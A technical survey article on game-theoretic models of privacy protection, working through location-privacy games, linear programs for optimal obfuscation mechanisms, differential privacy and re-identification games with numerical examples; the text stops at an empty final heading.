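# Game-theoretic models of privacy protection between a data releaser and an inference adversary

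## The players, their moves and what counts as a solution

Game-theoretic models of privacy protection treat the publication of personal data as a contest between a releaser and an adversary. The releaser holds the data and wants to publish something useful from it. The adversary reads the publication and tries to infer what the releaser meant to hide, such as where someone was, what illness they have, which person a nameless record describes, or whether someone's record is in the data. Researchers specify what each party can do and what each can gain or lose, then look for a pair of strategies that neither party would want to change alone. The releaser's strategy in that pair is a rule for releasing data.

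### One phone, three places

Take a phone app that needs its user's location, and a company that runs the service and would like to know more than the service requires. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the user only ever opens the app at home, at the office or at a clinic. Where she is at that moment is the secret, s. The phone sends a released value o, which may be a different place, and draws it at random by a fixed rule. This rule is the mechanism. It amounts to a table of probabilities p(o|s), the chance of releasing o when the secret is s. Here is one, with invented numbers:

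| True place (s) | Phone sends "home" | Phone sends "office" | Phone sends "clinic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Office | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Clinic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each row of the table sums to 1. Mechanisms without randomness have the same form. For example, a hospital that reports every age from 20 to 29 as "20–29" uses a table with a single 1 in each row.

The company does not start from nothing. Suppose it has learned from past use that she opens the app at home half the time, at the office 40 per cent of the time and at the clinic 10 per cent. These probabilities, π(s), are its prior. When a release arrives, a company that knows the table can update the prior by Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior:

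Pr(s|o) = π(s) · p(o|s) / Σ π(s′) · p(o|s′), where the sum runs over every possible secret s′.

If the phone sends "clinic", the numerators are 0.10 for home (0.5 × 0.2), 0.08 for the office (0.4 × 0.2) and 0.06 for the clinic (0.1 × 0.6). Dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives a posterior of 42 per cent home, 33 per cent office and 25 per cent clinic. A clinic visit now looks two and a half times as likely as before, but a company that had to guess one place would still guess home.

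*Protecting Location Privacy* (Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) models this situation as a game with a fixed order of play. Nature draws the true location s from the prior, and the phone draws a release o from the mechanism. The adversary sees o and draws a guess ŝ from an attack rule q(ŝ|o). The user's payoff is the distance between ŝ and s, and the adversary loses the same amount. Both sides know the prior and the mechanism, but only the user knows s.

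*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to assume that the adversary knows the mechanism. A releaser typically has to convince regulators or the public that the mechanism protects people, and has to disclose the mechanism to do so.

### What each side plays for

The payment in the location game is one of three payoffs in common use, the adversary's error. Averaged over everything random, it is

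Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · q(ŝ|o) · d(ŝ,s), summed over s, o and ŝ,

where d(ŝ,s) is a distance that the user chooses. Let d be 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. A company that sees no release guesses "home" and is wrong half the time. A company that sees the release and guesses as well as possible is wrong 36 per cent of the time. With d in kilometres, a near miss would count as a small error.

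The choice of d matters a great deal. When the phone sends "clinic", the company's best guess is wrong 58 per cent of the time, more than before the release, so by this measure the user has gained privacy, though a user whose only worry is the clinic would hardly agree. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, point out that a real eavesdropper would never announce what they were after, so the releaser has to decide exactly which features of the data to protect, a decision the mathematics does not make easier.

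A second kind of payoff is the information that the release leaks. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012) have the adversary state a probability distribution over the secret instead of a single guess. The adversary's penalty depends on how well that distribution fits the truth, and the privacy loss is the drop in expected penalty from seeing the release. If the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability placed on the true value, the drop equals the mutual information between secret and release, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the table above, the release leaks about 0.18 bits out of an initial uncertainty of 1.36 bits. The paper also defines maximum leakage, which is the leakage from the single most revealing release. The secret can differ from the data the user shares, such as an age group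 or a salary that someone could infer from that data.

The remaining payoff is money. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2015) models a medical centre that shares patient records without names, and a recipient who might link them back to people through an outside source such as a voter list. The centre earns a benefit v from sharing a record at a chosen level of detail. An attack succeeds with probability r, and a successful attack makes the centre lose an amount L, for instance through a fine. If the recipient attacks, the centre expects v − rL and the recipient expects rL minus the cost of the attack. Without an attack, the centre keeps v and the recipient gets nothing. The recipient therefore attacks only when rL exceeds the cost, whereas in the phone game the adversary loses nothing by guessing and so always guesses.

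None of these payoffs would make for an interesting game if protection were free. A phone that always sent "home" would leak nothing, and the app would be useless. The models therefore charge the releaser a utility loss, usually the average of a cost c(o,s) for releasing o when the truth is s:

Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · c(o,s), summed over s and o.

If any wrong place counts as a loss of 1, the example table has a utility loss of 0.4. Shokri and colleagues note that the right loss depends on the service. A weather app works with any point in the correct city, but a search for nearby places can return the wrong results if the location is off by a couple of kilometres.

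Zhang, Venkatesaramani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-Nash Generative Privacy Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, list the usual ways of weighing privacy loss against utility loss. The releaser can minimise either loss under a cap on the other, or minimise a weighted sum of both. Bell and colleagues use a weighted sum and give the legitimate reader of the data a distinct role, with a loss function separate from the eavesdropper's.

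### Equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. The 2012 location game is zero-sum because the user tries to maximize the adversary's error, subject to a cap on utility loss, while the adversary tries to minimize it. In a general-sum game, the players' interests need not be exactly opposed. The game between the medical centre and the recipient is general-sum because, if the recipient does not attack, it saves the cost of an attack and the centre avoids a possible fine.

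A small change in the phone user's goal can change the type of game. *Privacy Games* (Shokri, 2014) has the user minimise utility loss while keeping the adversary's error above a chosen floor. The adversary still minimises error, so the two objectives are no longer exact opposites. Both versions reduce to linear programs, optimisation problems that standard software can solve.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, here a table p and a guessing rule q, such that neither side does better by changing only its own. Shokri and colleagues illustrated this by running two mechanisms against two attacks. The mechanisms were the optimal table and a popular method that hides the true region among its nearest neighbours with equal probability. The attacks were the optimal one and one that inverted the noise with Bayes' rule but ignored the distance d. The user does best with the optimal table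 against the Bayes attack, but the adversary then gains by switching to the optimal attack. The adversary does best with the optimal attack against the neighbour method, but the user then gains by switching to the optimal table. The optimal table against the optimal attack is the only pairing in which neither side gains by switching.

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium applies the same test to games in which one side has information that the other can only assign probabilities to. The user knows where she is and the company has only a prior, so the company's best rule is the one that performs best on average over that prior. Zhang and colleagues define such an equilibrium for a data holder and an attacker who wants to know whose records are in a data set. In their game, the attacker's prior is subjective and may be wrong.

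A Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution when one side moves first and the other responds as well as it can after seeing that move. The first mover makes a commitment, a binding and visible choice of strategy, and must anticipate the reply. An app maker who publishes the mechanism moves first. So does the medical centre, which can work out whether the recipient would attack at each level of detail it might release, then pick the level that leaves it best off.

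In an ordinary game, the payoff of randomising between two moves is the average of their payoffs. Randomising between two mechanisms, however, can leak less than the average of what each leaks, so it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists when the payoff is leakage. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) proves that zero-sum games with this kind of payoff do have a Nash equilibrium.

### Why designing against one attack fails

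Tuning a mechanism until one plausible attack fails is simpler than modelling a game, but the result may not protect against an adversary that knows the mechanism. Suppose a phone sends "office" from home, "clinic" from the office and "home" from the clinic. A company that takes every report at face value is wrong every time, but a company that knows the mapping can invert it and be right every time. The user then suffers the largest possible utility loss and gets no protection.

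A mechanism designed against a fixed attack could be optimal by luck, so Shokri's description of such mechanisms as "always suboptimal" is slightly too strong. But the adversary chooses an attack after the mechanism is in place, and measuring privacy against a different attack can overstate the protection but never understate it.

MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, protects the people whose records were used to train a classifier. An attacker can often recognise those records by the classifier's high confidence on them. MemGuard adds noise to the confidence scores until a particular attack model can no longer tell training records from other records, and it leaves the predicted label unchanged. The original tests used attack models tuned on classifiers without the defence, and *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticised them for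 leaving out strategic adversaries. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), attacks that used only the predicted labels worked as well as they would have without MemGuard.

### Differential privacy, a guarantee without an adversary

Another response to the adaptive adversary is to leave the adversary out of the definition. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues did this in 2006 with differential privacy. A mechanism M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set A of possible outputs,

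Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A].

For a single secret such as a location, the condition becomes p(o|s) ≤ e^ε · p(o|s′) for every release o and every pair of secrets s and s′ that the user wants to make hard to tell apart. In the phone table, the largest ratio within a column is 0.6 to 0.2, or 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

The inequality involves only entries of the mechanism's table, with no prior, guess or distance. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two secrets equal the prior odds multiplied by p(o|s)/p(o|s′), so no release can shift any adversary's odds by more than a factor of e^ε, whatever they believed beforehand. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) extends this bound to consequences, arguing that including a person's data cannot raise their chance of losing health insurance, or of getting sales calls during dinner, by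 more than the same factor.

Differential privacy gives a relative guarantee, which is its main weakness compared with the game models. A company already nearly sure that she is at the clinic will stay nearly sure, and ε does not indicate how close its guess will be. Shokri therefore requires both a differential privacy bound and a minimum error for the adversary. Bell and colleagues add that differential privacy is a threshold that many mechanisms pass and was never meant to rank them.

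ε-differential privacy caps the mutual information between a secret and the output at ε when the secret is one record released on its own, as in the phone example. Ghosh and Roth remark that the same cap holds for a whole database, but they also prove that the exponents add up over everyone whose entry changes. The cap is then ε times the number of people, which is too loose to limit leakage much in a large database. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz show that differential privacy guarantees nothing about leakage in general.

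Some game models recover differential privacy as a special case, as Bon and colleagues do by assuming the worst prior from a certain family. Differential privacy is the most widely used privacy definition outside research, and the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed it. The US standards institute NIST has published guidelines for evaluating it, since a software vendor might otherwise promise that re-identification is impossible.

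### Two subjects with similar names

Cryptographers use the term "privacy games" differently. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes these games as probabilistic experiments between an adversary and a "challenger". In the standard membership game, the challenger draws a training set and flips a coin. Depending on the result, it either picks a record from the training set or draws a fresh one from the same population. It then trains a model, gives the model and the record to the adversary, and asks which way the coin fell. The adversary's score is twice the probability of a right answer, minus one, so random guessing scores zero. The challenger follows fixed rules, with no payoff and no choice of mechanism, so there is no equilibrium to find. The experiment measures how much a given system leaks, and a strategic model can use that measurement as a payoff. Shokri's *Privacy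 Games*, despite its title, is about the strategic kind.

Data markets are the other related setting. Ghosh and Roth study an analyst who wants to estimate how many people have an embarrassing medical condition and must pay each of them for the privacy they lose. A hospital already holds the true answers, so people can lie only about how much they mind the loss, and the auction must give them a reason to be honest about it. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) covers similar pricing schemes, which compensate data owners for privacy loss measured by differential privacy. The players in these markets act strategically over price, and none of them tries to infer a secret from the release.

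### Where the models came from

Statisticians have written about disclosure from published data since at least the 1970s, mostly without game theory. The location game of 2012 was a response to flawed testing of existing tools, which blurred or faked a phone's position. Their designers usually assumed in tests that the adversary knew neither the user's habits nor the algorithm, which made the protection look better than it was. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz published the information-theoretic version in the same year. They present it as an optimisation problem, but its structure is close to a game because the releaser picks a mechanism and an adversary who knows it forms the best possible belief.

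Wan and colleagues approached the subject from health policy in 2015. Researchers had repeatedly re-identified supposedly anonymous records, but Wan and colleagues objected that this showed re-identification was possible without showing how probable it was. Their game adds the recipient's decision whether to attempt re-identification.

Statisticians have taken up the strategic approach more recently. Bon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to make the sender of the data a player. But the 2012 model already had such a player, a phone user who commits to a mechanism and anticipates the attack.

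## Randomising one record against the best possible guess

Shokri and colleagues built their location game for apps that need a user's position only occasionally, such as for check-ins or finding nearby friends. These uses are far enough apart in time that the model treats each position as an independent draw from the prior π(s), which describes the user's habits, so the adversary learns nothing about a position from earlier or later releases. *Privacy Games Along Location Traces* (2016) extends the approach to positions that depend on one another.

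The user either maximises the adversary's error while keeping her own utility loss at or below Q, as in the 2012 game, or minimises her utility loss while keeping the adversary's error at or above d_m, as in Shokri's *Privacy Games*. The same method solves both problems, and it starts with the adversary.

### The best guess for each output

Suppose the adversary knows the mechanism p and answers output o with the guess ŝ. That choice adds

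G(o,ŝ) = Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · d(ŝ,s), summed over every secret s,

to the average error. The guess at one output has no effect on the error at any other, so the adversary can go through the outputs one at a time and pick the ŝ with the smallest G. Choosing at random among several guesses would give an average of their G values, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The adversary therefore never needs randomness, and the least error it can reach is

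E(p) = Σ min G(o,ŝ), with the minimum over guesses ŝ and the sum over outputs o.

The user usually needs randomness because she moves first, and an adversary who knows a deterministic rule can often undo it, as with the phone that swapped its three places in a cycle.

### One linear program

If the user knew the adversary's guessing rule, she could easily find her best mechanism with a linear program, because her utility loss and the adversary's error would both be sums of the unknown probabilities p(o|s), each multiplied by a known number. An adversary who knew the mechanism could find the best guessing rule just as easily. But each side's best choice depends on the other's, which Shokri calls a "dependency loop". Trying every rule is infeasible, since with 30 places and 30 possible outputs there are 30^30 (about 2 × 10^44) ways to assign one guess to each output.

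The formula for E(p) offers a way out, because the guessing rule no longer appears in it. It still contains minimums, which are not linear. However, the user only needs to keep them high, and a number lies at or below the smallest item in a list exactly when it lies at or below every item. So the program gains one auxiliary variable x(o) per output, which stands for the adversary's error there, and one inequality for each possible guess. Theorem 1 of *Privacy Games* states that the user's best mechanism solves this program:

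Minimise Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · c(o,s), summed over s and o, subject to

- x(o) ≤ Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · d(ŝ,s), summed over s, for every output o and every guess ŝ;
- Σ x(o) ≥ d_m, summed over o;
- Σ p(o|s) = 1, summed over o, for every secret s, with no p(o|s) below zero.

A solver can set x(o) below the adversary's true error at o, but if these lower values sum to at least d_m, so do the true errors. Conversely, any mechanism that meets the floor satisfies the constraints when each x(o) equals the true error. The program therefore allows exactly the mechanisms that meet the floor against the best attack, and it needs no variables for the adversary's guesses.

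The trick works only because the user wants the adversary's error to be large. To keep the error below some level, it would be enough for one guess per output to do well, and a linear program cannot require that at least one of several inequalities holds.

The 2012 program uses the same x(o) but maximises their sum subject to the cap on utility loss. As long as a looser cap would still allow more error, the two programs have the same solutions, even though one game is zero-sum and the other is not.

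Shokri and colleagues also give the adversary a program of its own. In the notation used here it is:

Minimise Σ π(s) · y(s) + z · Q, summed over s, subject to

- y(s) ≥ Σ q(ŝ|o) · d(ŝ,s) − z · c(o,s), with the sum over ŝ, for every secret s and output o;
- Σ q(ŝ|o) = 1, summed over ŝ, for every output o, with z and every q(ŝ|o) at least zero.

Here z is the penalty per unit of utility loss, and y(s) is the largest error that a user with secret s can obtain after subtracting that penalty. The two programs are duals, so their best values are equal and each side can compute its equilibrium strategy independently. At the solution, z is the extra inference error that the user would gain from one more unit of permitted utility loss. The paper prints the last term of the inequality with a plus sign, which must be a misprint, because the best z would then always be zero and the user's cap would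 have no effect.

With n secrets and m outputs, the user's program has nm + m variables, nm inequalities for the guesses, n conditions that probabilities sum to one, and the floor or cap. If the phone reports one of the same n places, there are 930 variables for 30 places and 90,300 for 300. Shokri describes the computation as quadratic for this program and cubic for the corresponding program with differential privacy, which needs an inequality for every output and every pair of secrets. The gap is smaller than this suggests because each guess inequality can involve all n secrets. At 300 places, the solver has to store about 27 million coefficients, while the differential privacy program has about 27 million inequalities with two coefficients each.

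The designer also chooses how many outputs are possible. A phone could report a set of places, such as a whole district, and 30 places have over a billion possible subsets. Shokri and colleagues note this option but let the phone report only single places.

### The test in Lausanne

The 2012 paper tested the program on phone traces from Lausanne, Switzerland. The researchers picked 11 people at random, took one month of their movements between 8 am and 8 pm, and divided an area of about 15 by 8 kilometres into 300 regions. Many regions had few visits, so the researchers kept the 30 most popular and set each person's prior to the share of visits to each.

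They compared the optimal mechanism with the nearest-neighbour method from the previous section, which hides the true region in a group. They varied the group's size from 1 to 30, including the true region, measured the utility loss at each size, and capped the optimal mechanism's loss at that value. Against the best attack, the optimal mechanism left the adversary with more error. The difference was largest under tight caps and disappeared at the loosest, where both methods gave the same error.

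The plots of reported regions suggest why. For one user, both mechanisms had a utility loss of 0.869, meaning they sent a false region 87 per cent of the time. The neighbour method concentrated its reports around the true region, while the optimal mechanism spread them over most of the map, including regions the user often visited. Reports of those regions are harder to dismiss as false.

The adversary's error also had a ceiling for each person. Beyond a certain utility loss, extra noise did not increase the error, because the adversary could already do no better than guess from the prior. For someone who uses an app from only one place, the ceiling is zero under any mechanism.

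Testing against a weak attack can make a weak defence look better than a strong one. Under loose caps, the neighbour method scored higher against an attack that ignores the distance d than the optimal mechanism did against the best attack. Against the same attack, the optimal mechanism never scored worse than the neighbour method, so comparing the first two scores would mean picking the wrong method.

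The researchers calculated these figures from each person's prior, assuming an adversary who holds exactly the same prior. The figures confirm that the mathematical guarantees hold for realistic habits, but the researchers did not run attacks on later movements left out of the priors.

### A secret with two values

The smallest useful case fits on a few lines. The secret is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A wrong guess costs the adversary 1, a false report costs the user 1, and the user wants the adversary's error to be at least 0.2. With no release at all, the adversary guesses A and has an error of 0.3, so the floor is attainable. The program is:

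Minimise 0.7 · p(B|A) + 0.3 · p(A|B), subject to

- x(A) ≤ 0.3 · p(A|B) and x(A) ≤ 0.7 · p(A|A);
- x(B) ≤ 0.7 · p(B|A) and x(B) ≤ 0.3 · p(B|B);
- x(A) + x(B) ≥ 0.2;
- p(A|A) + p(B|A) = 1 and p(A|B) + p(B|B) = 1, with no probability below zero.

The two inequalities on each x(o) correspond to the two possible guesses. Adding the left-hand inequalities for x(A) and x(B) shows that the adversary's error can never exceed the utility loss, so an error of 0.2 requires a utility loss of at least 0.2. This is because the adversary can always take the report at face value, and is then wrong exactly as often as the report is false.

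Many mechanisms reach this lower limit of 0.2. One hides some Bs by reporting two thirds of them as A, and always reports A truthfully. Another fakes some Bs by reporting two sevenths of the As as B, and always reports B truthfully. A third combines the two, reporting one seventh of the As as B and one third of the Bs as A. Under all three, 20 per cent of reports are false and the best possible guess is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

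| Mechanism | As reported as B | Bs reported as A | Highest certainty the adversary can reach | Uncertainty left, in bits | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding Bs | 0 | 2/3 | 100% (of B) | 0.69 | none |
| Faking Bs | 2/7 | 0 | 100% (of A) | 0.49 | none |
| Mixture | 1/7 | 1/3 | 86% (of A) | 0.69 | 1.54 |

Under hiding, a report of B can only come from a true B, so the adversary learns the secret with certainty in a tenth of all releases. Under faking, a report of A can only come from a true A, so the adversary is certain in half of all releases. Under the mixture, the adversary is never certain. The mixture's largest probability ratio is p(B|B)/p(B|A) = (2/3)/(1/7) = 14/3, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln(14/3) ≈ 1.54. Hiding and faking do not satisfy differential privacy for any ε, because each has an output that is possible from one secret and impossible from the other.

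The uncertainty column shows the conditional entropy, the average number of bits the adversary still lacks after seeing the release. Before any release, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits.

### Optimal mechanisms that nobody would want

The mixture does no better than hiding or faking on the program's objective, and in practice a solver may never return it. The optimal mechanisms form a line segment with hiding and faking at its ends and the mixture at its midpoint. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow and stops at a corner. It therefore gives the user either hiding or faking, both of which sometimes reveal her secret outright.

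Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, showed that this is true in general. For a given utility loss, the mechanisms that maximise the adversary's error form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region like the line segment above but usually with many more dimensions. All of these mechanisms have the same utility loss and the same adversary error. The proof treats the adversary's error as linear in the mechanism. The error is actually a sum of minimums, but the conclusion still holds when there are finitely many outputs.

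They illustrate the objection with what they call the coin mechanism. The user first finds the one place that would give the lowest quality loss, Q*, if she always reported it. For each query she then flips a weighted coin, reporting her true position with probability 1 − Q/Q* and the fixed place otherwise. In the two-value example, the fixed place is A, Q* is 0.3 and the coin selects her true value a third of the time, which is exactly the mechanism that hides Bs.

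The coin is optimal by the standard measures whenever the privacy distance d and the utility cost c are the same function, but it protects users poorly. When it shows heads, the adversary sees a position other than the fixed place and knows that it is true. When it shows tails, the app receives a location that may be across town, and its answer is useless. Oya and colleagues add that a user who gets a useless answer will probably ask again, and asking until the answer is good always reveals her location.

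A better choice of d would not avoid this problem, because d scores a guess against the truth without accounting for the adversary's confidence in that guess. The problem comes from averaging over all releases, so that one certain exposure can count as equivalent to several vague ones, even though many users would not consider them equivalent.

Whether an exposure matters also depends on what the adversary becomes certain of. Suppose B is a clinic and A is home. Hiding Bs reveals a third of clinic visits with certainty. Faking Bs never raises the adversary's belief in a clinic visit above 60 per cent, because two in five clinic reports are decoys, and the adversary can be certain only that the user was at home. A user who cares only about the clinic might reasonably choose faking, even though it leaves the least entropy of the three mechanisms and doubles the suspicion of a clinic visit on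 half of all releases.

### Adding further criteria

Oya and colleagues propose keeping average error and average utility loss, and using further measures to choose among the mechanisms that tie. They work out two such measures. Conditional entropy favours mechanisms that leave some doubt after every output, and a limit on worst-case utility loss rules out reports too far away to be useful. A 2011 paper by Shokri and others had rejected entropy as a measure of location privacy because it does not track the adversary's error. Oya and colleagues reply that entropy is useful as a second criterion for that reason. They do not recommend using it alone, because it does not depend on distance. Two candidate positions on the same street count for as much doubt as two in different cities.

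Their method for reaching the optimal set needs no linear program when d and c are the same. It starts with any mechanism and replaces each output with the place that has the lowest expected cost given that output. They call this remapping, and they prove that the result is always optimal in average error for its utility loss. After remapping, the adversary's best guess is the reported place, so error equals utility loss, and error can never exceed utility loss.

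The three-place phone table from the previous section is easy to improve. It had a utility loss of 0.4, and the adversary guessed wrong 36 per cent of the time. When the phone sent "clinic", the adversary's best guess was still home. If the phone sends "home" instead, the utility loss falls to 0.36 and the adversary's error stays at 36 per cent.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative procedure from information theory, finds the optimal mechanism with the most entropy. It starts from any mechanism and computes how often each output occurs overall. It then sets p(o|s) in proportion to that frequency times e^(−b·c(o,s)), rescales so that the probabilities for each secret sum to one, and repeats until the probabilities converge. The constant b controls the utility loss, and a final remapping makes the result optimal in average error. The mechanism is called ExPost, for exponential posterior.

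For the two-value secret with a utility loss of 0.2, this procedure produces a mechanism that reports 1 in 21 of the As as B and 5 in 9 of the Bs as A. Whichever value is reported, the adversary is 80 per cent sure that it is true, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, the most of any mechanism in the optimal set. But the mechanism's ε is 2.23, worse than the mixture's 1.54. The simplest rule, which flips one report in five whatever the truth, has the lowest ε in the set, ln 4 or about 1.39, but leaves only 0.65 bits.

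Entropy is a poor measure of the flaw that motivated its use. Hiding Bs, which exposes some secrets completely, leaves 0.688 bits, while the mixture, which exposes none, leaves 0.690. Hiding Bs also leaves more entropy than the rule that flips one report in five. Oya and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the adversary's error after the most revealing output, which is zero for any mechanism that sometimes gives the secret away. They leave designing mechanisms around those measures to future work.

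The experiments used check-ins from two social networks, Gowalla and Brightkite, in the San Francisco area, with 9,701 and 8,898 points of interest respectively. They compared six mechanisms, including the coin, ExPost and three that add random noise of different shapes. After remapping, all six were optimal in average error, as the theorem implies. On conditional entropy, ExPost did best, four others came close and the coin did badly. On a version of differential privacy adapted to distances, ordinary Laplace noise did better than ExPost.

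They then required every report to fall within 1.5 kilometres of the truth. Most mechanisms fell short of the best average error, and ExPost came closest. The limit also rules out any differential privacy guarantee of this kind, because such a guarantee requires every output possible from one place to be possible from all the others.

A smaller experiment tested the linear program itself on a grid of 25 cells, each labelled home, park, shop or café. Oya and colleagues solved it once for the distance between the adversary's guess and the truth, and once for whether the guess had the right label. Each solution was optimal on its own measure and poor on the other. The simplex method's solution had even less entropy than the coin, while a mechanism from the interior of the optimal set had far more. This may be the paper's most practical finding for anyone who uses the 2012 program as published,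 since the choice of algorithm can determine how much the adversary learns.

### Larger maps

Thirty regions are few for a city. Recent work has handled far larger maps, but with a different program that minimises utility loss under metric differential privacy and does not include the adversary's guess. Metric differential privacy requires p(o|s) ≤ e^(ε·d(s,s′)) · p(o|s′) for every output o and every pair of places s and s′, so nearby places must be hard to tell apart but distant ones need not be. Shokri solved a version that combines this condition with the lower bound on inference error, and shortened the computation by dropping the constraints between places more than a set distance apart. As he raised that distance, the loss of accuracy shrank towards zero.

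*PAnDA* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) builds on the same idea that distant places barely constrain each other. Liu and Qiu report that most earlier linear programs for metric differential privacy handled at most 100 places, and the later ones about 1,000. In their scheme, each user randomly selects a small set of "anchor" places related to her true one, and a server solves the program for the anchors alone. She then uses the anchors' probabilities to build her own. The method handled 5,000 places using about 15 per cent of them as anchors on average, with a utility loss about 36 per cent above the optimum. Since the choice of anchors reveals something about her true place, part of the privacy budget ε is used to protect that choice, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of always.

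*DISTA-LP* (Oluwole, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on up to 6,000 places on road maps of Rome, London and New York. The method took between half a second and five seconds on the Rome and London maps. The ordinary program had not finished after 1,800 seconds even at 2,000 places. Each user describes only the 20 or so places around her, compresses that description, adds noise and uploads it. The server then splits the large program into a small central one and many local ones. The noise is necessary because, with ε set to 4 per kilometre, uploads without it broke the privacy limit in 80 to 97 per cent of samples, depending on the type of data.

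The timings are the strongest part of this result. The audit of the uploads is meant to show that violations occur with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, but it uses only 100 samples. By the paper's own formula, 95 per cent confidence at that level would take about 180 million samples, even if none showed a violation. The utility figures are also odd, because the loss from ordinary Laplace noise is the same at ε = 4 as at ε = 10, though the average displacement should shrink by more than half.

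Neither shortcut carries over directly to the inference-error program. Under metric differential privacy, the constraint between two places loosens with distance, so a solver can ignore most pairs. In the inequality for x(o), however, distant places count for more because d(ŝ,s) is larger, and popular places count for more at any distance. A solver could still exploit the program's structure, since only the n conditions that probabilities sum to one and the single floor on total error link different outputs.

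When the privacy distance and the utility loss are the same, remapping can replace the full program, and Oya and colleagues had already used it on nearly 10,000 places in 2017. A user who measures the two differently, for instance one who wants to hide what kind of place she is in but measures inaccuracy in kilometres, has to solve the full program, which has 36 million variables for 6,000 places.

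## Who moves first, and what the other side can see

The phone user in the previous section publishes her table of probabilities, and the adversary then works out the best guess for each output. Most models of private release use this order, partly because it matches practice, where a phone maker ships its noise-adding code once and anybody can study it for years before choosing an attack. The order is also cautious, since du Pin Calmon and Fawaz describe an adversary who knows both the mechanism and the prior as the worst case of statistical knowledge.

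This caution could leave the releaser worse off if moving first were a disadvantage. Whether it is depends on the payoffs and on whether the adversary sees only the releaser's probabilities or also the result of the random draw.

### When the order makes no difference

Suppose a releaser can choose among several mechanisms and an adversary among several attacks. Mechanism i against attack j costs the releaser u(i,j), and the adversary gains the same amount. If the releaser picks mechanism i with probability x(i) and the adversary picks attack j with probability y(j), the average loss is

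Σ x(i) · y(j) · u(i,j), summed over i and j.

This payoff is linear in each side's probabilities, so if the other side's mix is fixed, moving probability from one option to another changes the average payoff at a constant rate.

If the releaser announces its mix x of mechanisms first, the adversary responds with the attack that causes the greatest loss. The releaser's best guarantee is the lowest v for which some x keeps the loss at or below v against every attack. If the adversary announces its mix y of attacks first, its best guarantee is the highest w for which some y keeps the loss at or above w against every mechanism. Playing those two mixes against each other gives a loss of at least w and at most v, so w cannot exceed v.

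By von Neumann's minimax theorem, w equals v, so neither side gains or loses by announcing its probabilities first. In the proof, each of the releaser's mixes is a point whose coordinates are its losses against each attack. Mixing mechanisms averages their losses, so these points form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. No point in the set has every coordinate below v, because v is the releaser's best guarantee. The region where every coordinate is below v is also convex, and a flat surface can separate any two convex sets that do not overlap. The slope of the surface between these two gives each attack a weight. No weight is negative, because the region extends downwards without limit, so the weights can be scaled to sum to one and form a mix for the adversary. Against this mix, the releaser loses at least v whichever mechanism it uses.

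The 2012 location game has this structure, with an added cap on utility loss. The user's and the adversary's programs in the previous section find the best result each side can guarantee, which is why their optimal values are equal. A user who publishes her mechanism therefore does no worse than one who could wait to see the adversary's guessing rule.

The theorem concerns announced probabilities. A rock-paper-scissors player can safely announce that she will play each move a third of the time, but not that she will play rock next.

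### When commitment pays

The theorem does not cover general-sum games, where moving first can be an advantage. Suppose a detailed release of some records is worth 10 to the releaser and a coarse one is worth 8. An attack re-identifies someone with probability 0.1 in the detailed release and 0.03 in the coarse one. Re-identification costs the releaser 100, which the adversary gains, and each attack costs the adversary 4. The average payoffs are as follows, with the releaser's first:

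| | Adversary attacks | Adversary does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed release | 0, 6 | 10, 0 |
| Coarse release | 5, −1 | 8, 0 |

If the releaser commits to a level of detail and the adversary sees it, the adversary attacks the detailed release but not the coarse one. The releaser would get 0 from the detailed release and 8 from the coarse one, so it chooses the coarse one.

Now suppose the adversary must decide whether to attack before it knows how detailed the release will be, perhaps because it must buy a voter list and hire an analyst in advance, and the releaser cannot commit to a level of detail. Then no pair of definite choices is stable. If the adversary expects a coarse release, it stays away, so the releaser would rather publish the detailed one. If it expects a detailed release, it attacks, so the releaser would rather publish the coarse one.

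The only equilibrium is mixed, and each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the releaser chooses the detailed release with probability x, the adversary's expected payoff from attacking is 6x − (1 − x), which is zero at x = 1/7. If the adversary attacks with probability y, the releaser's expected payoff is 10 − 10y from the detailed release and 8 − 3y from the coarse one. These are equal at y = 2/7, where the releaser gets 50/7, or about 7.14.

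Commitment therefore gains the releaser about 0.86 without making the adversary worse off, since the adversary's average payoff is zero either way. Without commitment, the adversary spends 4 on an attack two times in seven, which wastes 1.14 on average. The occasional detailed release offsets only 0.29 of that.

The releaser could do better still by committing to a probability of releasing detailed data and hiding the level of detail until the adversary has decided whether to attack. If it released detailed data slightly less than one time in seven, an attack would lose money on average, and the releaser would get nearly 58/7, or about 8.29. Outsiders would have to be able to check the commitment over many releases, since a single release would look the same whether or not the releaser had kept to its odds.

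The order matters here because an attack costs money. If attacks were free, the adversary would always attack, and the releaser would release coarse data and get a payoff of 5 whoever moved first.

### Scoring the adversary by logarithmic loss

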